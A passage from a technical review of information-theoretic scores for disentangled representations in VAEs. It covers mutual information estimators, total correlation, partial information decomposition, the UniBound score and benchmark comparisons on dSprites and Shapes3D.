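| WSEPIN (bits) | Information that no other component repeats | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The ranges for code C come from dividing zero by zero, because its table has a column and a row of zeros. Estimates from samples are rarely exactly zero, so in practice the scores divide one sampling error by another, and the result can fall anywhere in the range.

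WSEPIN gives code C the same score as code A because, like total correlation, it doesn't involve the factors. The score can also mislead on trained models. On dSprites, β-VAEs with β = 10 had the highest WSEPIN, but Do and Tran found that FactorVAE's components usually matched the true factors better. They conclude that a proper evaluation should use the factors.

### What single components and pairs can miss

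JEMMIG distinguishes code B from code C, so the table contains information that MIG doesn't use. But no score computed from the table can show that code C contains the shape. A code that stores colour in one component and an unrelated coin flip in the other has the same table as code C and also a JEMMIG of 1, although it contains no information about the shape.

Examining pairs of components would solve this case, because the two components of code C together give 1 bit about shape. But the problem returns if we add a third binary factor, size, and let the components be colour, size, and colour XOR size XOR shape. No pair of these components gives any information about shape, but all three together determine it. A score that examines up to k components at a time can miss a factor that takes k + 1 components to read. Testing every group soon takes a lot of computation, since ten components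 form 1,023 groups.

Copies can go undetected in the same way. Tokui and Sato describe a representation with one component for each factor and a second set of components that holds a rotated version of the first. Suppose there are 64 independent Gaussian factors and each component in the second set mixes all of them with equal weight. Each of these components has only about 0.01 bits of mutual information with any one factor, so it hardly reduces the gap, even though the second set as a whole contains all the information about every factor. Tokui and Sato's score, UniBound, therefore compares each component with all the others together.

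### Estimating mutual information

The codes in the two-bit example take only a few values, so counting is enough to fill in the table. The components of a trained model's codes are usually continuous, so the result depends on the mutual information estimator.

The usual method divides the range of each variable into bins and applies the definition to the observed frequencies:

$$\hat I(y;z)=\sum_{a}\sum_{b}\hat p(a,b)\log_2\frac{\hat p(a,b)}{\hat p(a)\,\hat p(b)}.$$

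With too few bins, the estimate misses real information, and with a single bin it is always 0. With too many bins, chance patterns look like information. For example, a component unrelated to the 40 orientations in dSprites has no mutual information with them. If its values are divided into 20 equally filled bins, the estimate is still about 0.6 bits with 1,000 samples and about 0.05 bits with 10,000. Using ten bins for each variable reduces the error at 1,000 samples to about 0.06 bits. This is consistent with the results of Carbonneau and colleagues, who used ten bins and found that 1,000 samples were enough for a fair estimate of these scores.

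Scores also depend on where the bins are placed. Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in its own component on an increasingly curved scale. Curving the scale doesn't change the true mutual information, but with bins of equal width, most samples fell into the middle bins and the scores dropped.

Do and Tran found on dSprites that RMIG changes little above about 200 bins. JEMMIG keeps rising, because each doubling of the number of bins adds about 1 bit to the entropy of a continuous component. The ranking of the models stayed the same as the number of bins changed, so JEMMIG values are comparable if everyone uses the same bins.

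For a VAE, many implementations bin only the encoder's means and ignore the noise. If a component's means vary only slightly and its noise is large, it carries almost no information, but the binned means can still appear informative. Do and Tran found that the widely used implementation by Locatello and colleagues usually overestimated MIG for β-VAEs with β of 20 or more, probably for this reason.

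Chen and colleagues instead sample from the encoder and use its known density q:

$$I(z_j;y_i)=\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(z_j\mid y_i)-\log_2 q(z_j)\big].$$

Here q(zⱼ | yᵢ) is the average of the encoder's densities over all images with that factor value, and q(zⱼ) is the average over the whole dataset. This avoids bins but takes more computation, since each value of q(zⱼ) on dSprites is an average over 737,280 images. The estimate used 10,000 samples for each factor value, which took a few minutes.

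For continuous components, Hsu and colleagues use a third method, which estimates densities from the distance to each sample's third-nearest neighbour. In their tests, the number of neighbours had little effect on this estimate, whereas binned estimates varied greatly with the choice of bins.

A result is more convincing when several estimators agree. In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to represent the actions in unlabelled videos, for later use in robots. Under three different estimators, its representation gave more information about the true actions than those of earlier models. They also report a MIG of 0.68, compared with 0.37 for the best earlier model, but part of this difference may arise because they scored their own representation as four blocks and each earlier one as a single block.

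All these methods work well for one component and one factor. WSEPIN and total correlation need the joint distribution of all the components, which is much harder to estimate. Ten components with 20 bins each have about 10 trillion cells, so binning is impractical. Do and Tran tried sampling on β-VAEs with 5 to 20 components. With 15 or 20, WSEPIN became unstable and some estimates of I(x; zⱼ | z₋ⱼ) were negative, although the true value cannot be. RMIG and JEMMIG were unaffected because they use one component at a time.

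### Total correlation from a small batch

Models such as β-TCVAE need an estimate of total correlation at every training step. Chen and colleagues showed why it is a natural target by splitting the penalty of the ordinary VAE, averaged over the data, into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)=I(x;z)+TC(z)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}D_{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

β-VAE raises the weight of all three, so it also penalises information about the input. β-TCVAE raises only the weight of the total correlation.

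The exact value requires q(z), an average over the whole dataset, so training uses a batch of M images instead. The resulting error is easiest to see from an identity that holds when the encoder adds noise to each component independently:

$$TC(z)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}I(x;z_j)-I(x;z).$$

To estimate I(x;z), the method compares the density of a code under its own image with the average density over a batch of M images. The code's own image supplies one of the M terms in that average, so the ratio of the two densities cannot exceed M and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ M bits, or about 9 bits for 500 images. The same limit applies to each I(x;zⱼ), but single components rarely reach it. When the whole representation carries more than log₂ M bits, the missing information appears as total correlation.

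Cheng and colleagues tested estimators on Gaussian components with a standard deviation of 1 and encoder noise of 0.1. Each component carries about 3.3 bits. If ten of them are independent, the true total correlation is 0, but the estimate from a batch of 500 is roughly 33 − 9 = 24 bits. A batch of 2,048, the size that Chen and colleagues used, lowers the estimate by only 2 bits. Lowering it to 0 would take a batch of about ten billion images. Two components don't cause this error, because their combined 6.7 bits are below the 9-bit limit for a batch of 500.

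Chen and colleagues' weighted estimator divides the batch sum by nM instead of M. This shifts the estimate by a constant, which doesn't affect training. Their stratified estimator gives each code's own image a separate weight. This makes the estimate of q(z) correct on average, but not the estimate of log q(z). Cheng and colleagues found stratified estimates fairly accurate for fewer than four components. With more components, the estimates were too high when the true total correlation was small.

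The error depends on the number of active components. If one of the ten independent components becomes pure noise, its 3.3 bits disappear from the sum and the estimate falls from about 24 to about 21 bits, although the true value is 0 in both cases. Cheng and colleagues show more generally that, for m independent components with m at least five, the estimate grows roughly like (m − 1) log M, and switching one off reduces it to (m − 2) log M. These expressions come from the extreme case in which each component alone is enough to identify its image within the batch, so that every term in the identity equals log M.

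Every active component therefore adds to a penalty on this estimate, even if the components are independent. Training will tend to switch a component off if this lowers the penalty by more than it worsens the reconstruction. Cheng and colleagues point out that having fewer components may even help disentanglement, but that the penalty isn't intended to switch components off and nobody knows how many it switches off in practice. The number of active components in such a model may thus partly reflect the batch size and the estimator, not only the data.

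FactorVAE avoids these estimators by training a second network to distinguish real codes from codes whose components were drawn independently. It then estimates total correlation from that network's confidence. Chen and colleagues note that this method tends to underestimate total correlation and requires training an extra network.

For Gaussian components, a formula gives total correlation directly from the covariance matrix Σ:

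$$TC=\tfrac12\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log_2\Sigma_{jj}-\log_2\det\Sigma\right).$$

It takes little compute even for many components, but it gives 0 whenever the components are uncorrelated. Cheng and colleagues found this misleading for Kumar and colleagues' model, which penalises correlations. Pairs of its components were almost uncorrelated but clearly dependent, and both components in a pair represented the same hue.

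Even an accurate estimate may be for the wrong variables, because training penalises the total correlation of the noisy codes, while later tasks usually use the encoder's means. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the second mean is always a tenth of the first, so the means have infinite total correlation. If the noise variance is 0.01 in the first component and 1 in the second, the noisy codes have a total correlation of only about 0.007 bits. In their experiments, adding a penalty on the noise variance brought the total correlations of the means and the noisy codes close together.

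## Measuring redundancy and synergy among many components

Scores that use one component at a time, such as MIG, can miss both a factor that must be read from several components together and a copy that is spread over many components. Partial information decomposition addresses both problems by comparing one component with all the others as a group. Williams and Beer introduced it in 2010 for any set of sources and any target. In work on disentanglement, the sources are components and the target is a factor.

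### Four parts of the information about a factor

Let a be one component, b the group of all the other components, and y a factor. The decomposition splits the information that a and b together give about y into four parts:

- Redundant information, R, is available from a and also from b.
- The unique information of a, U_a, is available from a but not from b.
- The unique information of b, U_b, is available from b but not from a.
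- Synergistic information, S, is available only from a and b together.

Three equations connect the parts to ordinary mutual information:

$$I(a;y)=R+U_a,\qquad I(b;y)=R+U_b,\qquad I(a,b;y)=R+U_a+U_b+S.$$

The three equations cannot determine the four unknowns, because adding the same amount to R and S and subtracting it from both unique parts leaves all three equations true. Researchers usually remove this freedom by adding a definition of redundancy.

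The difference between synergy and redundancy doesn't depend on that definition. It equals the interaction information:

$$J=I(a;y\mid b)-I(a;y)=I(a,b;y)-I(a;y)-I(b;y)=S-R.$$

J is positive when synergy exceeds redundancy and negative when it is smaller. Tokui and Sato define interaction information as R − S, so the signs in their formulas are reversed in this notation.

In code B, which stores colour twice, let a be the first copy of colour. In code C, which stores colour and colour XOR shape, let a be either component. The values in bits are:

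| | I(a;y) | I(b;y) | I(a,b;y) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code B, colour | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Code C, shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

If no part may be negative, these values have only one solution. In code B, R must be at least 1 bit because S = R − 1, and at most 1 bit because source a provides no more than 1 bit. The whole bit about colour is therefore redundant. In code C, neither source alone provides any information about shape, so R is 0 and the whole bit is synergistic. MIG is 0.5 for both codes.

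The solution is not always unique. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that the nonnegative solutions form a range whose width is the smallest of I(a;y), I(b;y), I(a;y | b) and I(b;y | a). The width is zero if one source gives no information about the factor, as in code C, or adds none beyond what the other source gives, as in code B.

The decomposition is not fully determined for a factor that equals 1 only when two independent fair bits a and b are both 1 (a logical AND). Each bit gives 0.311 bits of information about the factor and the two together give 0.811, so J = 0.189. Redundancy can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits. As it rises, synergy rises from 0.189 to 0.5 bits and each unique part falls from 0.311 bits to 0. The three mutual informations do not determine how much of the information from a is the same as the information from b.

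### Bounds and the UniBound score

Instead of choosing a definition of redundancy, Tokui and Sato calculate the range for each part. If all the parts are nonnegative, then

$$\max(0,\;I(a;y)-I(b;y))\;\le\;U_a\;\le\;I(a;y)-\max(0,-J),$$
$$\max(0,-J)\;\le\;R\;\le\;\min(I(a;y),\,I(b;y)),$$
$$\max(0,\,J)\;\le\;S\;\le\;\min(I(a;y),\,I(b;y))+J.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U_a − U_b = I(a;y) − I(b;y). Since U_b cannot be negative, U_a is at least I(a;y) − I(b;y).

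The UniBound score averages this lower bound over the factors, using the best component for each:

$$\text{UniBound}=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{1}{H(y_i)}\max_j\,\max\!\big(0,\;I(z_j;y_i)-I(z_{-j};y_i)\big),$$

where z₋ⱼ is the group of all components except zⱼ. The formula is that of MIG with the runner-up replaced by the whole group. The group gives at least as much information as any of its members, so UniBound can never exceed MIG. If UniBound is much lower, the other components together reveal far more about the factor than any one of them does alone.

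Code A scores 1, and codes B and C both score 0.5. Like MIG, the UniBound score alone therefore cannot distinguish a duplicated factor from a hidden one, but the bounds on R and S can. UniBound and MIG also both give a perfect score to a code that stores colour and shape in one component. Tokui and Sato leave this kind of entanglement to future work.

Computing the score takes only two mutual information values for each pair of component and factor, however many components there are. The full set of bounds also requires the mutual information between the factor and all the components together. In a VAE that adds noise to each component independently, the density of a group is the product of its members' densities. The researchers average this product over the whole dataset instead of a small batch, which avoids the batch-size error that affects estimates of total correlation.

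Treating every component as a separate source would require far more computation. Van Santen and colleagues count 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and 7,828,352 for six. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more variables. Comparing one component with the rest is practical, but it doesn't show which of the other components hold the shared information.

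### Entangling a clean representation on purpose

To test the scores, Tokui and Sato took good representations and entangled them by a controlled amount α. Their redundancy attack keeps the original components z and appends the same number again:

$$\tilde z=(z,\;\alpha Uz+\varepsilon).$$

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise and U is a matrix that rotates or reflects z without stretching it. At α = 0 the new components are pure noise. As α grows, they become a less noisy second copy of z. If U leaves z unchanged, each new component copies one old component, and MIG detects the copy. The researchers instead chose a U that mixes the components. With five components, each new one weights its counterpart in z by 0.6 and each of the other four by −0.4.

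The synergy attack buries the original components in noise and appends the noise itself:

$$\tilde z=(z+\alpha U\varepsilon,\;\varepsilon).$$

Nothing is lost, because subtracting αUε recovers z exactly, but doing so requires many components at once.

The effect of both attacks can be calculated exactly for a toy model with five independent standard Gaussian factors. Each component equals its factor plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and so gives ½ log₂ 101 ≈ 3.33 bits about it. Under the redundancy attack, the scores are

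$$\text{MIG}=\frac{1}{\log 2\pi e}\log\frac{101\,(1+0.65\alpha^2)}{1+1.01\alpha^2},\qquad \text{UniBound}=\frac{1}{\log 2\pi e}\log\frac{101\,(1+0.01\alpha^2)}{1+1.01\alpha^2}.$$

Under the synergy attack, both scores have the same value. The formulas give:

| Strength α | MIG, redundancy attack | UniBound, redundancy attack | Either score, synergy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
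| 1 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| No limit | 1.47 | 0 | 0 |

Under the strongest redundancy attack, the five new components together give all 3.33 bits of information about every factor, but the most informative of them gives only 0.32 bits by itself. MIG subtracts only those 0.32 bits, while UniBound subtracts all 3.33. The synergy attack also lowers MIG, because it destroys the information that each original component gives by itself.

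The scores exceed 1 because the factors are continuous. Both scores divide by the factor's entropy, which is an upper limit on mutual information only when the factor is discrete. The differential entropy of a standard Gaussian, a continuous variable, is 2.05 bits, so the score is 3.33/2.05 ≈ 1.63. With noise of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would be about 3.25. In this toy model, only changes in a score are meaningful, not its distance from 1.

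### Redundancy and synergy in trained models

Tokui and Sato then trained four kinds of VAE (β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and JointVAE), each with six components, on dSprites and Shapes3D. JointVAE has five continuous components and one that takes a few discrete values. Shapes3D has 480,000 images and six factors: the hues of the floor, wall and object, and the object's scale, shape and orientation. They trained each model eight times and kept the best half of the runs for each score, so different scores may describe different runs.

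UniBound mostly agreed with the other scores. The one notable exception was on dSprites, where FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound. FactorVAE's components had little redundancy in pairs but a lot as a group, which the bounds on redundancy confirmed.

The researchers also looked at the bounds for each factor. They called a factor disentangled if the lower bound on unique information was above the upper bounds on redundancy and synergy. If both bounds on redundancy were clearly above those on synergy, they called it redundant, and in the opposite case synergistic. They called the remaining cases flat. On dSprites, the results were:

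| Factor | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | JointVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Flat | Redundant | Flat | Redundant |
| Scale | Synergistic | Redundant | Disentangled | Redundant |
| Orientation | Synergistic | Flat | Synergistic | Redundant |
| Horizontal position | Synergistic | Redundant | Disentangled | Redundant |
| Vertical position | Synergistic | Redundant | Disentangled | Redundant |

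The labels are rough, because the researchers assigned them by inspecting plots and ignored the error bars. Even so, β-VAE and FactorVAE fail in opposite ways, and the same remedy is unlikely to help both. The results also depend on the dataset. On Shapes3D, all four models stored the wall and object hues redundantly, and all but JointVAE disentangled the floor hue.

FactorVAE's redundancy is surprising because its training penalises total correlation. An identity connects the two quantities:

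$$-J=I(a;b)-I(a;b\mid y)\le I(a;b).$$

Redundancy can therefore exceed synergy only if the component depends on the rest of the representation. FactorVAE estimates total correlation with a second network. Tokui and Sato conjecture, though they did not test this directly, that this network detected dependence between pairs of components but missed it among larger groups.

JointVAE's redundancy probably has a different cause. Its training pushes the information penalty of the continuous components towards a fixed target, here 40 nats. Total correlation accounted for about 25 nats of the trained model's penalty on dSprites, and lower targets gave less redundancy.

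The researchers also applied the redundancy attack to their best β-VAE and β-TCVAE models. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not detect it. MIG fell slightly, by less than the usual difference between training methods, while UniBound fell sharply.

### Minimising synergy instead of dependence

The identity above shows that if the components are independent, redundancy cannot exceed synergy, but independence does not limit the synergy. For example, Code C has a total correlation of 0 and a full bit of synergy about shape. Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, therefore proposed training models to minimise synergy instead of dependence.

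They illustrate the idea with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's colour words "grue" and "bleen". Something grue is green by day and blue by night, and something bleen is the reverse. To predict how a grue object looks, a speaker also has to know the time of day, just as a reader of code C needs both components to find the shape. But which description has less synergy depends on what is being predicted. If a poisonous jellyfish were green by day and blue by night, a warning about it would be shorter with the word "grue".

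Ver Steeg and colleagues use the pixels of the input as the targets, so their method needs no factor labels. They considered several measures of synergy. The simplest subtracts the information in the single components from the information in the whole:

$$I(z;x_i)-\sum_{j=1}^{m}I(z_j;x_i),$$

where xᵢ is one pixel. With two components, this is the interaction information, and it has the same weakness: a value of zero can mean that synergy and redundancy cancel out. They chose a measure from neuroscience, correlational importance, because it is easy to calculate. It compares the true prediction of a pixel with one that treats the components as independent pieces of evidence:

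$$p_{CI}(x_i\mid z)\;\propto\;p(x_i)\prod_{j=1}^{m}p(z_j\mid x_i).$$

The synergy is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prediction p(xᵢ | z) and the simplified prediction p_CI(xᵢ | z). Suppose a pixel shows the shape. With code A, the simplified prediction is perfect, so the synergy is 0. With code C, neither component alone gives information about the shape, so the simplified prediction is 50/50 and the synergy is 1 bit.

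However, correlational importance can be positive even without synergy. Suppose two components are the same noisy copy of a binary pixel, so both are wrong in the same 10% of cases. The second component adds no information, but the simplified prediction counts the same evidence twice and becomes overconfident. Correlational importance is then about 0.18 bits, although no information requires both components. Training to reduce it therefore discourages some redundancy too.

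In an ordinary autoencoder, training sets the decoder's weights freely. Ver Steeg and colleagues instead calculate them from the joint statistics of each component and each pixel, so that the decoder always makes the simplified prediction. Since the decoder cannot use combinations of components, the encoder has to learn components that are each informative on their own.

They tested the method on images of three-letter words made from handwritten letters. Each position had eight possible letters, which gives 512 combinations. The 149 that are English words formed the training set, and the other 363 formed the test set. Each model had nine components, enough for three binary ones per letter. A good representation would use separate components for each position, so it could also reconstruct combinations that are not words. Because the letters in English words are not independent, the researchers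 expected methods that look for independent components to do badly.

Their concentration score measures how far the decoder weights of a component spread over the three positions. It is 0 if each component affects only one letter and about 1.10 if the weights spread evenly. Lower values are better in every column:

| Method | Training error | Test error | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal synergy, binary | 12.9 | 48.1 | 0.56 |
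| Minimal synergy, Gaussian | 58.7 | 91.3 | 0.67 |
| Independent component analysis | 49.8 | 85.2 | 0.82 |
| InfoMax | 49.8 | 85.2 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 36.0 | 73.7 | 1.07 |
| Autoencoder trained on noisy inputs | 38.3 | 76.4 | 1.08 |

(InfoMax is another method that looks for independent components.)

Both minimal-synergy models separated the letters better than the other methods. The binary version also had the lowest reconstruction errors, but the Gaussian version had the highest. The test suits the method because each letter occupies its own pixels, so a component that is informative about single pixels tends to belong to a single letter. In dSprites, by contrast, shape, scale and position all affect the same pixels. The comparison did not include a VAE. Ver Steeg and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and add that some synergy may be desirable or even necessary.

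### The dispute over how to measure redundancy

In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 proposed measures for filling the gap that the three equations leave, and find no consensus among researchers. The disagreement began with Williams and Beer's original measure, which Tax and colleagues later applied to small Boltzmann machines.

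Critics objected to how Williams and Beer's measure handles a target made of two independent bits when each source is a copy of one of them. Code A in the two-bit example is such a case if colour and shape are treated as a single composite factor. The measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the two components are independent. Many later measures instead give 1 bit of unique information for each component. Both answers fit the bounds, which allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit.

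The choice of redundancy measure can change a study's conclusion. A popular measure, minimum mutual information, sets R to the smaller of I(a;y) and I(b;y). Van Santen and colleagues show that it always gives the largest synergy of any nonnegative decomposition. In one of their simulations, the sources affected the target without any interaction term in the model. Another nonnegative measure could set about 68% of the synergy found with minimum mutual information to zero.

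Some of the properties that researchers want are also incompatible. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that three of them cannot hold together, even with two sources:

- No part is negative.
- Relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.
- Redundancy about a pair of targets equals the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known (the target chain rule).

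Code A illustrates the proof when the target is the pair (colour, colour XOR shape). The redundancy between the two components can be calculated one variable at a time, in either order. If colour comes first, the shape component gives no information about it, and once colour is known, the colour component adds nothing, so the total is 0. If the XOR comes first, neither component alone gives any information about it. But once the XOR is known, colour and shape determine each other, so both components give the full bit about colour. The total is then 1 bit, although the order should make no difference.

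Further conflicts arise with three or more sources. Gutknecht (2026), in *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known*, proves that a chain rule for sources that are already known is also incompatible with nonnegative parts. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, attribute these conflicts to the scheme of labelling each part by the groups of sources that provide it. If the sources are two independent bits and their XOR, and the target is all three, some widely wanted requirements produce three parts of 1 bit each, although the total information is only 2 bits. They also construct two systems with identical parts but different total information, so no rule can recover the total from the parts alone.

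Riedl and Rosas accept that no measure is best for every purpose, and advise researchers to choose one that suits their data and question. Tokui and Sato avoid the choice by using bounds. They compare one component with a single group, so the conflicts that require three sources don't affect them. They don't need a chain rule either, because Matthias and colleagues derive the same bounds on redundancy from nonnegativity alone.

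But the bounds require nonnegative parts, which the three equations don't guarantee. According to Liardi and colleagues, only 10 of the 19 measures guarantee nonnegative parts for two sources. Supporters of the others interpret a negative part as, for example, misinformation. In the AND example, one measure that allows negative parts gives about 0.56 bits of redundancy, well above the upper bound of 0.311, and −0.25 bits of unique information for each source.

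Every measure that satisfies the three equations gives the same two differences, S − R = J and U_a − U_b = I(a;y) − I(b;y). The lower bound on redundancy minus the lower bound on synergy is always −J, as is the difference between the upper bounds. The labels "redundant" and "synergistic" for trained models therefore depend only on J, and FactorVAE's redundancy on dSprites outweighs its synergy under any of these measures. The label "disentangled", which was given to β-TCVAE for scale and position, is based on comparing unique information with the other parts and holds only if the parts are nonnegative.

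## How far the scores agree, and what they do when components outnumber factors

Hand-made codes show that two scores can disagree, but not how often they disagree about trained models. In the largest test, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths each and 50 random seeds per setting, or 1,800 models per dataset. The first version of the study covered seven datasets and more than 12,000 models, and the 2020 version added an eighth dataset, which brought the total to more than 14,000. Every model had ten components, so the results describe agreement only at that size.

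### Agreement at a fixed size

The researchers ranked the models by seven scores: BetaVAE, FactorVAE, MIG, SAP, DCI disentanglement, Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, and the interventional robustness score, which measures how little a component changes when other factors change. On dSprites and two of its variants, most of the rankings were strongly correlated. The modularity ranking was the clear exception, and the robustness ranking agreed only partly with the others. On the other datasets, the correlations were mild. The pairs that agreed most closely were BetaVAE with FactorVAE, and MIG with DCI disentanglement.

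Even two scores that agree closely overall can differ sharply on particular models. Two models trained on Shapes3D looked about equally disentangled when the researchers changed one component at a time and watched the decoded image. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77. The second had 0.33 and 0.94, so the two scores ranked them in opposite orders.

To find the source of these differences, Locatello and colleagues split each score into a table relating factors to components and a formula that reduces the table to one number. When all the formulas used the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness agreed closely, as expected, since all three measure compactness. DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. Changing the table while keeping the formula also changed the ranking of the models. The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement therefore doesn't mean they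 measure the same property. In the trained models, factors and components tended to match either one to one or many to many, so modularity and compactness tended to be high or low together.

The random seed affected the scores about as much as anything the researchers chose. On average, the kind of model explained 37% of the variance in the scores. The kind of model and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the remaining 41%. The best settings didn't carry over well to other datasets or scores. Settings chosen for a high score on one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 82% of the time on the same dataset and score, but only 60% of the time on another dataset, and 53% when the score changed as well. If two representation sizes are compared with one training run each, any difference could easily be due to the seed.

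Carbonneau and colleagues did vary the size, training 36 β-VAEs on each of two datasets, Cars3D and SmallNORB (photographs of toys), with six values of β and 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 components. The scores' rankings of the models often agreed only weakly, and some were reversed, even between scores designed for the same property. Someone tuning β and m would therefore have picked a different model depending on the score. Because the experiment changed both β and m, we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement is due to size. Some of it probably is, since spare components weaken the link between modularity and compactness.

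In their hand-built codes, MIG is zero whether every component mixes two of the eight factors equally or all eight, while DCI falls gradually as more factors are mixed. DCI also distinguishes two copies of a factor from four, which MIG cannot. With eight components in total, DCI's completeness score, computed with a random forest, was 0.7 for two copies per factor and 0.4 for four.

But completeness depends on m even when nothing relevant changes. If a factor is divided equally between two components, the formula gives

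$$C=1-\log_m 2,$$

which is 0 for m = 2, 0.67 for m = 8 and 0.90 for m = 1,000. Adding 992 dead components to an eight-component code would make it look considerably more compact.

### Whether high scores help with later tasks

Researchers wanted disentanglement partly because later tasks should then need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by predicting the factors from each representation, using logistic regression or boosted trees trained on 10 to 10,000 examples. Higher scores correlated with higher accuracy on the dSprites variants and to some extent on Shapes3D, but the correlation was weak or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Disentanglement also may not have caused the higher accuracy, because some of the scores partly measure how much information a representation contains.

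To measure how much the models needed more examples, they divided the accuracy with 100 examples by the accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher scores didn't reliably have higher ratios. The ratio is flawed because a model with low accuracy at both sample sizes gets a high ratio, as some of these models did.

This negative result is narrow, because few of the models were well disentangled and predicting the factors doesn't depend much on how the information is laid out. Locatello and colleagues expect disentanglement to help more in tasks that depend on the layout, and cite evidence from fairness and from abstract visual reasoning, where a system has to reason about the factors in a sequence of images.

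Researchers also hope that disentanglement will help models generalise to new combinations, so that a model that has seen red triangles and blue squares can handle a blue triangle. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, tested this with disentangled models, which typically reached DCI-based scores above 0.95. They gave each model two images and the name of a factor, and trained it to draw the first image with that factor's value taken from the second.

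The researchers trained models on dSprites without any images of squares in the right half. The training set still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right. When given a square on the right, the models usually produced a shape in the correct place, but it was the wrong shape, often an ellipse. The error was already present in the representation, where the codes of the unseen squares overlapped with those of images seen in training. The result was the same on Shapes3D, while on MPI3D the codes shifted less but became more variable.

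The models did succeed when the factors in the missing combinations didn't interact, for instance when they affected separate parts of the image. They also succeeded when only a few combinations were missing, which may explain some earlier, more optimistic reports. Montero and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise each factor without learning how the factors jointly produce an image. The disagreement continues, and *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes the link between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as still unclear, with interacting factors as the hard case.

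### Testing the scores on encoders with known faults

With a trained model, a surprising score can be the fault of the model or of the score. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, removed the first possibility by not training anything. They drew factors at random and computed the components from them with a known formula, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples. They then checked four properties that a score should have:

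1. It doesn't depend on how strongly the factors are correlated, as long as the encoder stays the same.
2. It is perfect when the encoder recovers every factor that can vary freely, and lower when one of these is missing.
3. It doesn't change when an encoder gets extra components but identifies the factors equally well, apart from an error that disappears as n grows.
4. It is close to 0 when the components are unrelated to the factors.

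MCC fails on the first property in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose that two factors with variance 1 have a correlation ρ, and each component is its own factor plus ε times the other, with ε between 0 and 1. The correlation between a component and its factor is then

$$r=\frac{1+\varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2+2\varepsilon\rho}}.$$

For ε = 0.5, the correlation between a component and its factor is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. The MCC rises by the same amount, although the encoder mixes the factors as before. DCI disentanglement is instead too low, and was near zero for all but the mildest mixing.

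The first property conflicts with Almudévar and Ortega's criterion that a mixed representation should score higher as its factors become more dependent. The property concerns the encoder, while the criterion concerns the information the encoder delivers on a particular dataset.

The second property matters when some factors follow from others. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, sensors record a circuit whose four factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and current times resistance gives the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that stores only temperature and current therefore keeps all the information about the four factors.

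MCC cannot detect dropped factors, because it scores only the pairs it forms. It stayed at 1 even when the encoder kept only one of ten independent factors. When one factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly treated dropping it as harmless. When the dropped factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage does, R² and DCI counted the omission as a loss, while MCC stayed at 1. A sufficiently flexible predictor could in principle compute the voltage from the other two factors, so the failure of R² and DCI may be partly due to the predictors and the sample size.

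Joshi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, dropped factors get no importance and DCI disentanglement stays at 1, but in their experiment the score fell steadily as they dropped independent factors. It likely fell because the importances from boosted trees normally add up to 1 for each factor, even one that the trees cannot predict.

### Adding components to a hand-built encoder

For the third property, the researchers gave the encoder more components than factors in four ways. At twice as many components as factors, the scores still separated entangled encoders from disentangled ones. As the ratio grew, they went wrong in different directions:

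| What the components hold | Effect of a larger m/d |
|---|---|
| Scaled copies of single factors | MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement all stay stable |
| One nonlinear component per factor, plus nonlinear mixtures | R² collapses |
| Linear mixtures of all the factors | DCI disentanglement rises from about 0.42 at m/d = 1.5 to 0.80 at m/d = 10 |
| Each factor spread over its own group of components | MCC falls from about 0.85 at m/d = 2 to 0.65 at m/d = 10, while DCI disentanglement stays near 1 |

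(The paper lists ratios only up to 3 for this experiment, although it reports results up to 10.)

The third row is the most worrying for anyone comparing sizes, because the larger encoder looks much better disentangled but is just as mixed. The likely explanation is geometric. Suppose there are five independent factors and every component is a mixture of them with random weights. Among 8 such components, the one closest to a given factor typically has a correlation of about 0.75 with it. Among 50, the closest typically has a correlation of about 0.90. A predictor can then rely on five components that happen to lie near the factors, which makes its importances look well separated. Those five are fairly clean, but most of the other 45 still mix all five factors.

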